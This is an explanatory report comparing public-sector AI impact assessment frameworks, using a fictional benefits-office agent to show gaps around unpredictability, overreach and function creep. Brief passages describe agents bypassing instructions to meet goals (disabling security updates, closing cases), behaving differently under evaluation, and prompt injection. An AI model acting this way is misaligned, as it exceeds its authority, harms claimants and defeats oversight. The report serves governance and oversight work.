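# Assessing the risk of unpredictable and scope-expanding AI in public agencies

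## What agencies are being asked to assess

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag suspicious invoices, check faces at passport gates, copy data out of application forms and summarise meetings. These examples come from the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, wrote for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. Many governments require an impact assessment of such systems before and during use. This is a structured questionnaire or report on the harms a system could cause and the safeguards against them. An official then authorises the system for an approved use, which specifies its purpose, data, users, tools, permissions and effect on the agency's decisions.

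In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that public agencies assess the impact of the algorithms they use. They drew on environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment. They mostly had in mind systems that did one job, such as scoring defendants for risk or matching pupils to schools. Agencies now also have to assess systems that behave differently from one run to the next and may take actions nobody approved.

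### From proposal to approval

Agencies buy most of their systems. Reisman and colleagues took New York City's procedure as their model: the agency identifies a need, publishes a solicitation, runs a competition, vets the winner, negotiates a contract that oversight offices approve, and registers it with the comptroller. They wanted the assessment done before the agency signs the contract, while it can still bargain or walk away. Agencies acquire some systems without buying them. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, so the city council knew less about it.

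Within the agency, the project team carries out most of the assessment. *1. Basic information*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, separates the assessing officer, who completes the form, from the accountable owner of the use case and from the officer who approves it. The assessing officer may be a risk specialist or a policy officer from the business area. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends that the team include lawyers, security staff, experts in the service concerned and the people who will use the system, as well as technical staff.

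The risk owner is the official who accepts the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to delegate this responsibility and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the programme's results. Those officials know the service best, but they also have the most to gain from launching the system. OMB therefore requires each agency's Chief AI Officer to set up an independent review, which must take place before anyone accepts the risk of a "high-impact" use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

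A central digital office outside the agency writes the common rules and often keeps a register, but it seldom makes the decision itself. The UK's National Audit Office notes that individual departments remain responsible for security, data protection and assurance. The Western Australian Government has an accountable executive inside the agency approve the self-assessment, which then goes to the central Office of Digital Government. Canada went further in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required a system at the highest of four impact levels to have the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

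A regulator becomes involved when a particular law applies. Reisman and colleagues write that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority if it finds its system to be high-risk. An auditor usually becomes involved later and asks whether the agency knew why it was using AI, who was accountable, and what evidence supported the approval.

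### How a public agency differs from a firm

Someone whose benefit claim is wrongly refused has no other agency to apply to and may need the money that week, whereas a customer wrongly refused a refund by a shop's chatbot can complain, sue or shop elsewhere. The agency also acts with legal force. The Treasury Board of Canada defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers conferred by law and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests".

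Two duties follow from that position. The first is to act lawfully. An agency may do only what its powers allow, so an action that an AI system takes without authority can be legally defective even if it was sensible. The second is to follow fair procedures, which includes giving reasons. The 2023 Canadian text required that clients receive a meaningful explanation when a decision at the higher impact levels denied them a benefit. AI-generated text makes it easy to appear to meet this duty without doing so, because a fluent letter can give a reason that played no part in the decision.

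The contrast with firms has limits, since data protection law also binds companies and few people can choose who holds their credit record. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) nevertheless assigns government "an elevated responsibility to adopt AI safely". The best argument for that higher standard is that government can compel people to deal with it.

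### From scoring tools to agents

A scoring tool takes a fixed set of facts about a person and returns a number, such as the likelihood of fraud, which is used in one decision. An assessor can ask what data the tool uses, how often the score is wrong, and for whom. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* suits this kind of system well. Of its 65 questions on risk, nine concern the algorithm and one concerns the administrative decision it makes or supports.

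General-purpose AI is a model or assistant that people can use for many tasks, with no single purpose built into its design. Microsoft's Copilot, which the National Audit Office describes as the main approved AI tool in UK central government, drafts emails, summarises reports, analyses data and generates code. OMB requires an impact assessment to state the AI's "intended purpose". For an assistant like Copilot, an accurate statement would be either a long list of uses or a phrase too vague to test the tool against.

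An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through software tools, beyond producing text for a person to read. Cyber security agencies from five countries describe the parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Agents differ greatly in how much they do alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* sets out four levels, using the task of arranging a meeting:

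- Assistive: software suggests times, and a person sends the invitations.
- Semi-autonomous: the system drafts an invitation for a person to approve.
- High autonomy: the system books the meeting under delegated permission and notifies the user.
- Adaptive autonomy: the system monitors people's availability and proposes or makes changes within set limits.

An AI agent is harder to assess in the older way because its output is a sequence of actions. The error rate for a single score has no direct equivalent when the system may take four steps on one case and fifteen on the next, in an order nobody specified. The legal effect also may not come from any single step. Reading a file, asking for a document and drafting a letter can each look like clerical work, but together they determine what a caseworker sees and therefore what they decide.

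### A fictional benefits office

A fictional benefits office that pays income support wants to use an AI agent, built on a supplier's general-purpose model, to handle 200,000 cases a year, or about 800 each working day. The agent may read case files, request missing documents from claimants and draft letters, which a caseworker checks and sends. It may not suspend payments or close cases. The agent falls under two levels of the Canadian scale because its letters need approval and its document requests do not.

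Official advice conflicts on whether the office should start at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and benefit files contain sensitive information about health, income and family. The Government of Canada is more permissive. Its list of useful tasks for an agent includes reviewing incoming applications and verifying their completeness against eligibility rules, provided that public servants make the final decisions. Since the fictional office could cite official advice for either choice, it has to base its case on the particulars of its own system.

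### Why behaviour is hard to foresee

Unpredictability in such a system has three sources, and a check for one can miss the others entirely.

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input because it chooses each fragment of text from a range of probable ones, usually with an element of chance. With a chatbot, this produces two wordings of one answer, but with an agent, an early difference affects the steps that follow. On one run, the fictional agent requests a bank statement and drafts a letter. On another, it also requests a tenancy agreement, which delays the claim by three more weeks. Because a single successful trial proves little, testers have to run the same case many times.

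Behaviour can also change when conditions or the model change. The UK Government warns in its toolkit that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against, and that new data, model updates and shifts in how people use a tool can cause new risks. The fictional office might test its agent thoroughly in the spring, and the supplier might then replace the underlying model in the summer. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents based on language models may also behave differently during an evaluation, so good results from an obvious test are weaker evidence than they would be for a fixed formula.

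Other effects arise only when the system interacts with other systems and people. In its guide to agents, the Government of Canada describes an illustrative case of a service agent designed only to draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand, tickets start to close because the ticketing software automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies, and some clients receive incomplete service. Testing the agent on its own would not have exposed the fault.

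The fictional office could have a similar problem. Suppose its older payment software suspends a payment whenever a requested document doesn't arrive within 28 days. The agent is allowed to request documents but not to suspend payments, yet an unnecessary request could still lead to a suspension. Claimants also use their own tools, and the National Audit Office warns that automated tools outside government can cause surges in online submissions.

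### How a system leaves its approved use

Even a system that behaves consistently can end up doing work that nobody authorised. This may happen through its own actions, its users or its supplier.

Overreach is an action by the AI system itself that falls outside its approved use. The software may allow actions that the agency has not authorised. If the fictional agent's account in the case system includes the right to close cases, only a written instruction prevents it from doing so, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve an objective. In its example, an agent told to maximise a system's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to clear a backlog of benefit claims could take a similar shortcut by closing cases. Outsiders can also cause overreach by hiding instructions in a document that the agent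 will read, which is called prompt injection.

Function creep happens when people or institutions extend a system to purposes beyond those first approved. A manager at the fictional office might notice how well the agent summarises files and start using the summaries to pick claimants for fraud checks. Function creep often starts with pilots, and the National Audit Office lists "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among their main pitfalls. The risk is greater in the United States, where OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum risk practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. A pilot that quietly becomes permanent may never have gone through the full set of checks.

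Staff can also extend a system's role without meaning to, by gradually starting to treat its suggestions as decisions. This is called automation drift, and the Government of Canada attributes it partly to pressure of work. In the fictional office, if each of the 800 daily cases produces one letter and a proper check takes three minutes, checking takes 40 hours a day, the full working time of more than five people. If the office assigns only two people to the job, most of the agent's letters will go out without a proper check, whatever the approval document says about human review.

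Suppliers can change a system without any action by the agency. The National Audit Office reports that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now include AI tools by default, and that other mainstream products run AI in the background, where users do not always notice it. An update to the fictional office's software might add and switch on a feature that automatically resolves dormant cases. No member of staff would have chosen it, and unless somebody reads the release notes, the office might first learn of it from claimants.

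Approval is therefore provisional. The Government of Canada advises departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. A reassessment trigger is a change or event that an agency names in advance as requiring a new assessment.

### Risk, expected loss and deep uncertainty

The UK Government defines a risk as a potential future event that affects an organisation's objectives and outcomes. For a public agency, those objectives have to include the interests of the people it serves. Otherwise, wrongly closing a benefit case would count as a gain because it saves the agency money.

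Assessors often compare risks by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one in 1,000 of the fictional office's cases produces a faulty letter, and correcting each letter costs £50. With 200,000 cases a year, the office should expect 200 faulty letters and a loss of £10,000.

Suppose instead that the agent closes 20,000 cases overnight, and each closure costs £100 in emergency payments and staff time, for a total of £2 million. If the chance of this in a given year is 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.005 × £2 million, again £10,000. The two risks have the same expected loss, but the first is a steady series of errors that caseworkers can correct, while the second leaves thousands of households without money in the same week. The mass closure is a remote worst case, meaning a very harmful outcome with a low or poorly known probability.

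The 0.5% is also much less well supported than the other figures in the sum. Staff can count faulty letters in a sample and refine their estimate each month. But nobody at the fictional office has seen a mass closure, and the UK Government acknowledges that AI projects lack the historical data to estimate such likelihoods. One competent assessor might put the chance at 0.01% a year and another at 5%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The expected loss could then be anywhere between £200 and £100,000. This is deep uncertainty, a state in which assessors cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities of the outcomes. Averaging the two estimates would produce a single number but add no evidence.

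## What existing public-sector frameworks ask and what they leave out

An assessor at the fictional benefits office could start from the forms and guides that central governments have written for this purpose. The main ones are Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making with its scored questionnaire, New Zealand's Algorithm Charter and Algorithm Impact Assessment, the UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit, the US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, Australia's government AI policy with its assessment tool, and Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act. All six cover the harm a system could do to the people it affects, but they are much weaker on actions that nobody authorised and on harm that arises from several systems together.

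### Which frameworks bind

Canada's directive is compulsory for about 97 federal institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces are outside it for statutory reasons. National security systems are also outside it, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as security allows. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a central review board for an exception. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the improvements.

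In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 required federal agencies to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI within a year of April 2025. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, but an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a practice in writing if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. In Australia, the version of the Digital Transformation Agency's policy that took effect in December 2025 made impact assessment compulsory for uses within its scope.

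The EU AI Act is legislation, so it has more force than any of these, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, points out that the Act is not specifically a law on public administration, although Articles 26 and 27 place duties on public bodies that deploy AI. Article 27 requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved changes to the Act on 16 June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) says the changes took effect on 27 July and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date matters for Article 27 because it covers the Act's list of high-risk uses. The August 2028 date covers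 AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

If the fictional office were in an EU country, it could therefore launch its agent in late 2026 without an Article 27 assessment, though data protection law would still apply.

New Zealand and the UK rely on persuasion. New Zealand's charter, released in July 2020, is a set of six commitments that agencies choose to sign. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* helps signatories keep those commitments but leaves each agency free to adopt the assessment documents "or aspects of them". The UK Government's toolkit, published as guidance on 8 September 2026, encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service, but does not require them to.

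### What brings a system into scope

Canada's directive applies to a system only if a federal department uses it; the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since; it plays a part in an administrative decision; it replaces or assists human judgement; and it is in live use. A system can be in scope even if a human makes the final decision. The Government of Canada counts a summary of a client's information as in scope if officers use it to determine eligibility. Clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, is out of scope.

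The fictional agent checks forms for blanks and chooses which further documents to demand. The first task would not bring it under the directive, but the second probably would, since it takes judgement and affects whether and when someone gets paid. A general-purpose assistant raises a harder problem because it can come into scope without anyone buying, installing or changing anything. It is out of scope while caseworkers use it to tidy up emails, but in scope once one of them asks it to summarise a claimant's file before deciding the claim. A department that checks the directive only when it acquires software will miss this change.

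Governments also treat pilots differently. Canada's rules cover a small trial once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, whereas OMB has an exemption for limited pilots. An eight-week trial of the fictional agent on real claims would therefore need an impact assessment in Canada but might not need one in the United States.

The EU Act relies on a list of high-risk uses, which Marchetti says include essential public services, access to employment, justice, border control and policing. Deciding eligibility for public benefits is on the list. But the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and an office could argue that an agent that collects documents and drafts letters only prepares work for a caseworker. That argument is weaker if caseworkers seldom change what the agent prepares.

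Australia's tool starts with a risk rating and requires a fuller assessment if the rating is medium or high. The UK toolkit has no entry test and is meant for anyone who designs, buys, runs or delivers products that use AI.

In New Zealand, an agency first completes a short Algorithm Threshold Assessment, which screens for systems likely to have a "material impact" on people. Under Stats NZ's definition, a decision has a material impact if it could reasonably be expected to affect rights, opportunities or access to critical services "in a real and potentially negative or harmful way". Assessors consider who might be affected, how severely and for how long, and how likely the risk is. Decisions that would probably have only minor or "highly unlikely impacts" do not count as material.

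The full questionnaire has a section on best and worst cases, where agencies describe the worst case both when the system works and when it fails. But an agency whose only serious worry is an unlikely worst case may never reach that section, because the entry test excludes improbable risks.

The benefits office's agent would trigger the full process through its ordinary work, because Stats NZ lists decisions on access to social welfare among its examples of material impact. The gap matters more for systems whose ordinary work is harmless. Stats NZ's example of a tool unlikely to have a material impact is one that automatically sends internal diary invitations from a mailbox. That is sensible for a simple scheduler, but an AI agent doing the same job might also be able to read and send everything in the mailbox, including claimants' medical evidence. The chance that it would forward such a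 file to the wrong person might be tiny, so on a literal reading of the test the agency could skip the full process.

Stats NZ partly addresses this by saying that an agency should complete the full assessment if it answers "Unsure" to any screening question. An assessor who cannot say how unlikely a harm is can therefore reach the worst-case section by answering "Unsure". This works only if the assessor admits uncertainty, and a project team in a hurry has a reason to write "highly unlikely" instead.

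### What the assessor has to answer

Canada turns the answers into a score. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Data and the impact on people have the largest shares, with 55 and 52 points, while the algorithm has only 15. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover consultation and safeguards. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, Canada deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

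Suppose the fictional office's agent scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and falls in Level III. If the office earns 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, the deduction lowers the agent's score to 76.5, or 45%, which falls in Level II. With 59 points, the office gets no deduction and the agent stays in Level III. The 2023 text of the directive required a human to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so a single point for, say, consultation could determine whether the directive itself required a human decision.

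The level determines what the department must do next. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review of projects at Levels II, III and IV. The department must also publish the final assessment, so claimants and journalists can see how it rated its own system.

The UK toolkit has no such overall score. Instead, the project team identifies individual risks and scores each for likelihood and impact, using bands that a later section examines. The toolkit groups roughly 150 questions under nine categories of risk: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. It tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem", which is close to the opposite of New Zealand's entry test.

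Several of the UK questions deal with unexpected events that happen to the system. Teams must consider whether it performs as intended in "less than ideal conditions" and whether unexpected data could cause new security or safety problems. None of the listed questions is about whether the system might take an action nobody authorised, or what would happen if the agency started using it for something else. The fictional office could test its agent on blurred scans and half-completed forms, answer every question honestly, and never find out that the agent's account allows it to close cases.

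The toolkit comes close to both subjects elsewhere. Its main text contains the warning about shifts in how people use a tool. Its suggested safeguards include keeping the system's scope narrow, but it offers this as a remedy for AI that fails to deliver its expected benefits. There is also a spreadsheet workbook where teams record the risks they have found and their planned responses. A team that had already thought of overreach could enter it there, but the listed questions would not have prompted the thought. Separate guidance, the UK government's *AI governance*, tells project teams to assess how likely the service is to be "misused or exploited". This covers people's use of the system but not actions the system might take by itself.

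New Zealand's pairing of worst cases would help here. The fictional agent might fail and send a letter to the wrong claimant, but even if it works as designed, its document requests can set off automatic suspensions in the older payment software. An assessor who considers only malfunctions will miss the suspensions, which could well hurt more people.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public body to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. The body must then notify the market surveillance authority. OMB's assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, a plan for reassessment, and the findings of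 the independent review. The official who accepts the remaining risk must do so on the record. Both lists start from an intended purpose, and neither includes what the system could do with its access beyond that purpose.

### What counts as a change

Function creep usually happens after approval, so the rules on reassessment matter as much as the original questions. Canada has the most precise rules. Its government requires a new assessment when a department significantly modifies a system, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients, using it for a related service, or passing it to another department for a different service. The fictional office would therefore need a new assessment if a manager began using the agent's summaries to select claimants for fraud checks.

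Supplier updates are harder to classify. Canada does not require a new assessment for routine maintenance, security patches, or retraining that does "not significantly impact" a system's capabilities or functioning. With a conventional scoring tool, the department can rerun a standard set of cases and compare the scores. With an agent built on a supplier's model, it may need extensive testing to find out whether an update is significant. The department therefore often cannot tell whether a reassessment is required without doing one. A cautious office would treat every replacement of the underlying model as significant until its own tests showed otherwise.

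The UK Government advises reassessment "as required", and suggests that teams consider it when the underlying model is updated or after trial releases. This is sound advice, but it gives an auditor nothing definite to check. Article 27 requires a public body to update its assessment when any of the listed elements changes or goes out of date. A new purpose would trigger an update, but a new model that does the same job in a different way might not.

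### The frameworks side by side

The table below applies nine tests to each framework. Each cell gives the closest provision, which is often much weaker than the test itself.

| Test | Canada | New Zealand | UK | United States | Australia | EU, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability across runs | Whether the algorithm learns during use | Section on reliability | Performance in unexpected situations | Testing before deployment | Questions on reliability and testing | None |
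| Actions outside authority | Description of the system's capabilities | Section on human oversight | None in the listed questions | Human oversight and a fail-safe | Readiness to intervene or switch off | Human oversight arrangements |
| Change of purpose | New assessment for a new service or client group | Purpose and context determine entry | In the main text, not the listed questions | Statement of intended purpose | Review after a material change | Update if the described use changes |
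| Supplier updates | New assessment if capabilities change significantly | Section on procurement and monitoring | Suggested reassessment after a model update | Monitoring after deployment | Questions on monitoring | Update if a listed element changes |
| Worst cases of low probability | Scores for severity, duration and reversibility | Worst-case section, behind an entry test that excludes "highly unlikely" impacts | Scenarios "however unlikely" | Potential impacts on rights | Ratings of likelihood and consequence | Harms "likely" to affect people |
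| Combined effects of several systems | One project at a time | One algorithm at a time | Links to business-critical functions | One use at a time | One use at a time | One system at a time |
| Agents the agency did not deploy | Risk that someone exploits the system | Misuse or attack from outside | New "threat actors" | Security monitoring | Questions on security | None |
| Named reassessment triggers | Yes, with examples | A new or different algorithm | Examples only | The agency sets its own schedule | Material change | Change in any listed element |
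| Power to refuse | Higher levels add conditions; no failing score | Decision-makers judge whether the risk is acceptable | Avoidance is one of four options | Non-compliant high-impact uses must stop | An approving officer decides | Notification, with no permission needed |

The frameworks' most surprising weak point is variability, given how often governments describe AI as unpredictable. Canada's questionnaire covers whether an algorithm will "learn and evolve" as it is used. But the fictional agent could handle the same claim differently on two runs even if it learned nothing from its cases. An assessor could raise this under general questions about reliability, but could also answer those questions with the average result of a single test.

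Governments assess each project separately so that one official can be accountable for each assessment, which explains the row on combined effects. Stats NZ acknowledges that a project may involve several algorithms but for simplicity refers to "an algorithm" throughout. The UK question about business-critical functions comes closest to an exception. None of these provisions would reliably lead the fictional office to examine its agent and its payment software together.

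Security questions also don't cover most of the AI agents that the public will use. A claimant's assistant might upload forty documents when asked for one, or submit the same appeal every morning. A search for threat actors would find nothing, because no one is attacking the office. But if a tenth of claimants used such tools, the office's own agent would be working under conditions that nobody had tested.

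The last row matters most to an official under pressure to launch. Canada's scale has no failing score. A project that scores 100% is placed in Level IV, which has the strictest conditions. The 2023 text required Treasury Board approval at that level, and the Board could refuse, but no answer on the form obliges it to. Stats NZ warns more bluntly than most that completing the process does not mean that an algorithm "is fine to proceed". The UK Government considers avoidance suitable when a risk's potential impact and the cost of mitigating it are both too high. The decision then depends on the department's appetite for risk. The toolkit says the department's board should approve that appetite, and describes it as the most challenging part of any risk framework to define.

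### The case for leaving things out

It would be unfair to judge each of these documents as a complete framework. The UK Government calls its list of questions a starting point. Stats NZ says that its documents do not contain every requirement, and that an agency may still need a privacy impact assessment and should involve its security and legal teams. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* shows that Canada's guide to AI agents is separate from the directive. Another team may cover what one form leaves out.

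Sometimes another team's review catches the problem. If the fictional manager wanted to use the agent's summaries for fraud checks, a privacy officer should object that the office collected the information for another purpose. A security specialist should notice that the agent's account can close cases. But suppose the agent requests an unnecessary document. It has permission to make requests, it uses data it is entitled to see, and no outsider has interfered with it. The privacy and security reviews could both approve the agent, and the claimant could still lose a month's income. Somebody has to be responsible for checking whether the agent's actions, taken in sequence, stay within what the office approved. An impact assessment is the natural place for this check because each of the other reviews covers only part of the problem.

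The defence based on length has some merit, because staff who face a long form tend to paste in old answers. In the UK list, a question about what processes are in place if issues are discovered, and whether they are fast enough, appears in almost the same words under five headings, and few teams will think about it afresh the fifth time.

That repetition also shows that the UK Government could fill two of the most serious gaps and still shorten the list. It could replace four copies of that question with two new ones: what could the system do with its access beyond what the agency has approved, and who would have to agree before staff used it for something new?

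### What an assessor can know before use

Canada's instructions largely avoid a more basic objection to impact assessments, which is that they assume assessors can know in advance the effects that appear only in use. The Government of Canada accepts that the risks of automated decisions are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They then review it on a schedule, more often if the system affects many people or its environment changes quickly.

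The objection applies more strongly to the score. An official can look up in the law before launch whether a decision is reversible. Tests can partly show how well a system performs for clients with different needs. The office has to watch caseworkers to learn how much they will come to rely on the system's summaries. A questionnaire that converts answers into points cannot show which are facts and which are guesses, so a total based mainly on guesses looks as reliable as one based on evidence.

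Canada's rule for missing answers makes this worse. If the answer to a question is unknown, the department must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, since an office gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low as possible. If full knowledge would give the fictional agent its 90 points, but the office cannot yet answer questions accounting for eight of them, it enters 82, or 49%, and the agent moves from Level III to Level II because the office knows less about it. The second assessment before launch may correct this if the office has learned the answers by then, but it may not have if the agent's behaviour varies. New Zealand's rule, under which "Unsure" leads to more scrutiny, is clearly better for such systems. An agency bound by the Canadian rule could limit the damage by listing its unknown answers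 beside the score and calculating what the level would be if each took the highest value.

Some information can come only from records kept after launch. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, proposed that departments document complaints, "unexpected impacts" and cases in which staff override the system, and use these records to correct faults. At the fictional office, caseworkers might reject three of every 100 draft letters in April and 12 in June. A questionnaire completed in March could not have included those figures. The rise would still need interpreting, because it might mean that the letters had got worse or that staff had started reading them carefully.

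## Defining the approved use and anticipating its extension

The fictional benefits office can log every letter its agent drafts and every document it requests. Auditors can use those logs to detect a departure from the approved use only if someone has defined that use precisely. Suppose the project team writes that the agent "will support caseworkers in processing income support claims efficiently, with appropriate human oversight". An agent that closed dormant cases or ranked claimants for fraud checks would fit that description, so even with a complete log, an auditor could not show that it had departed from its approved use.

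### A statement that someone can check

The Government of Canada advises departments to document the data an agent can access, the tools it can use and the actions it can take, and to give each agent a clearly labelled permission level such as "draft only". The table applies that advice to the fictional office and adds other details an assessor needs. The last column lists the record that would show a departure from the approved use.

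| Element | Vague version | Testable version | Where a departure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support claims processing | Find documents missing from income support cases, request them, and draft letters about them | Log of the agent's actions |
| People affected | Claimants | Adults who claim or receive income support, except anyone with an open appeal | Status of each case the agent opens |
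| Data | Relevant case information | The file of the case in hand; no other claimant's file and nothing from the fraud team | Log of files opened |
| Users | Authorised staff | Caseworkers in the income support team | Login records |
| Tools and permissions | Case-management tools | Read files, request documents from a fixed list of 12 types, save draft letters; no power to send letters, close cases or suspend payments | Account settings and log of attempted actions |
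| Effect on decisions | Caseworkers stay in control | A caseworker checks every letter; no payment stops solely because a claimant missed a request from the agent | Review times; suspensions matched to requests |
| Volume | Expected demand | At most 1,000 cases a day and two document requests per case | Daily counts |
| Model version | The supplier's current model | The exact version that the office tested | Version number in each log entry |
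| Expiry date | Ongoing, subject to review | 31 March 2027, unless the approving officer renews it | Renewal record |

The effect on decisions is the hardest element to write because it depends on who reads the output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing that is not yet peer-reviewed, gives the example of an incident summary. The summary looks like an administrative convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The fictional office should therefore write down where the agent's output may go. The rule about missed requests covers the most dangerous route, since staff can check each suspended payment against the agent's requests.

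The approved volume has to be low enough for staff to do the checking described in the statement. At three minutes a letter, two caseworkers who each work seven and a half hours a day can check 300 letters a day. If the office can spare only those two, it should approve 300 letters a day, not 1,000.

Each statement also needs a named owner. The Government of Canada advises departments to appoint a delegate for absences and to pause an agent when its ownership is unclear. An expiry date also protects against neglect, since anyone who wants the agent to continue must request renewal. But the office must keep enough staff who can do the work by hand, or the approving officer will have no real choice about renewal.

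The office can test its wording before launch, for example by asking two people outside the project to mark 20 invented log entries as inside or outside the approved use. If they disagree on an entry, the wording is too vague. If they mark half of a caseworker's ordinary work as outside the approved use, the wording is too narrow, and staff will soon ignore it.

### Purpose and modification in the EU AI Act

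An agency in the EU also has to consider how the supplier describes the product. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An agency that buys a system can approve a narrower use, but this does not change the provider's intended purpose. If the fictional office built its own agent on a supplier's model and put it into service under its own name, it would be the provider from the first day.

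Suppliers of general-purpose AI have a commercial reason to describe its uses broadly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. The May 2026 draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the EU's AI Act means.

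Keeping a caseworker in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission holds that human involvement "has no effect" on classification, because it cannot change what the system is for.

A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A caseworker who pastes an appeal file into a tool meant for new claims is misusing it in this sense, even if they mean no harm. The mention of other systems helps an assessor notice connections like the one between the fictional agent and the older payment software.

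A "substantial modification" is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A provider can therefore plan for some updates in advance, but the limits of such planning are still unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject.

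A deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats an organisation as a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The last case matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose the fictional office licenses a writing assistant whose supplier has clearly and consistently excluded decisions about benefits. If managers then instruct staff to use it to determine who is eligible, the office may take on the provider's duties, including a conformity assessment that it would probably lack the technical records to carry out. The supplier may have to help, since CERRE notes that the change can affect the original provider too.

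Article 25 does not apply when an agency moves a system from one use that is not high-risk to another, such as from summarising meetings to summarising complaints. The agency has to use its own approved-use statement to identify that change.

The timetable also gives agencies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The European Commission's draft specifies that this is the final deadline for older systems, which come under the rules earlier if their design changes significantly. An agency that redesigns an old system could bring its duties forward by more than two years, so its lawyers should see the plans first.

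### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data whether or not AI is involved. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, quotes the principle in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

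The word "incompatible" is hard to interpret. A claimant sends the fictional office a bank statement to prove her income. If a manager later wants the agent to search it for signs of fraud, he could argue that preventing fraud is part of running the benefit. She could reply that she supplied the statement to support one claim and did not agree to be treated as a suspect. Kornweitz notes that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible and how anyone negotiates the answer. He adds that police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the principle on grounds of national security.

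Kornweitz describes a proposal by Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build the restriction into predictive systems, which would pause when a new use might be incompatible and wait for a person to clear it. He objects that a pause can hurt people who need the system to process their case. At the benefits office, a household could be left waiting for money while a manager settles a question about data. A safer design would halt the new use and let the approved one continue.

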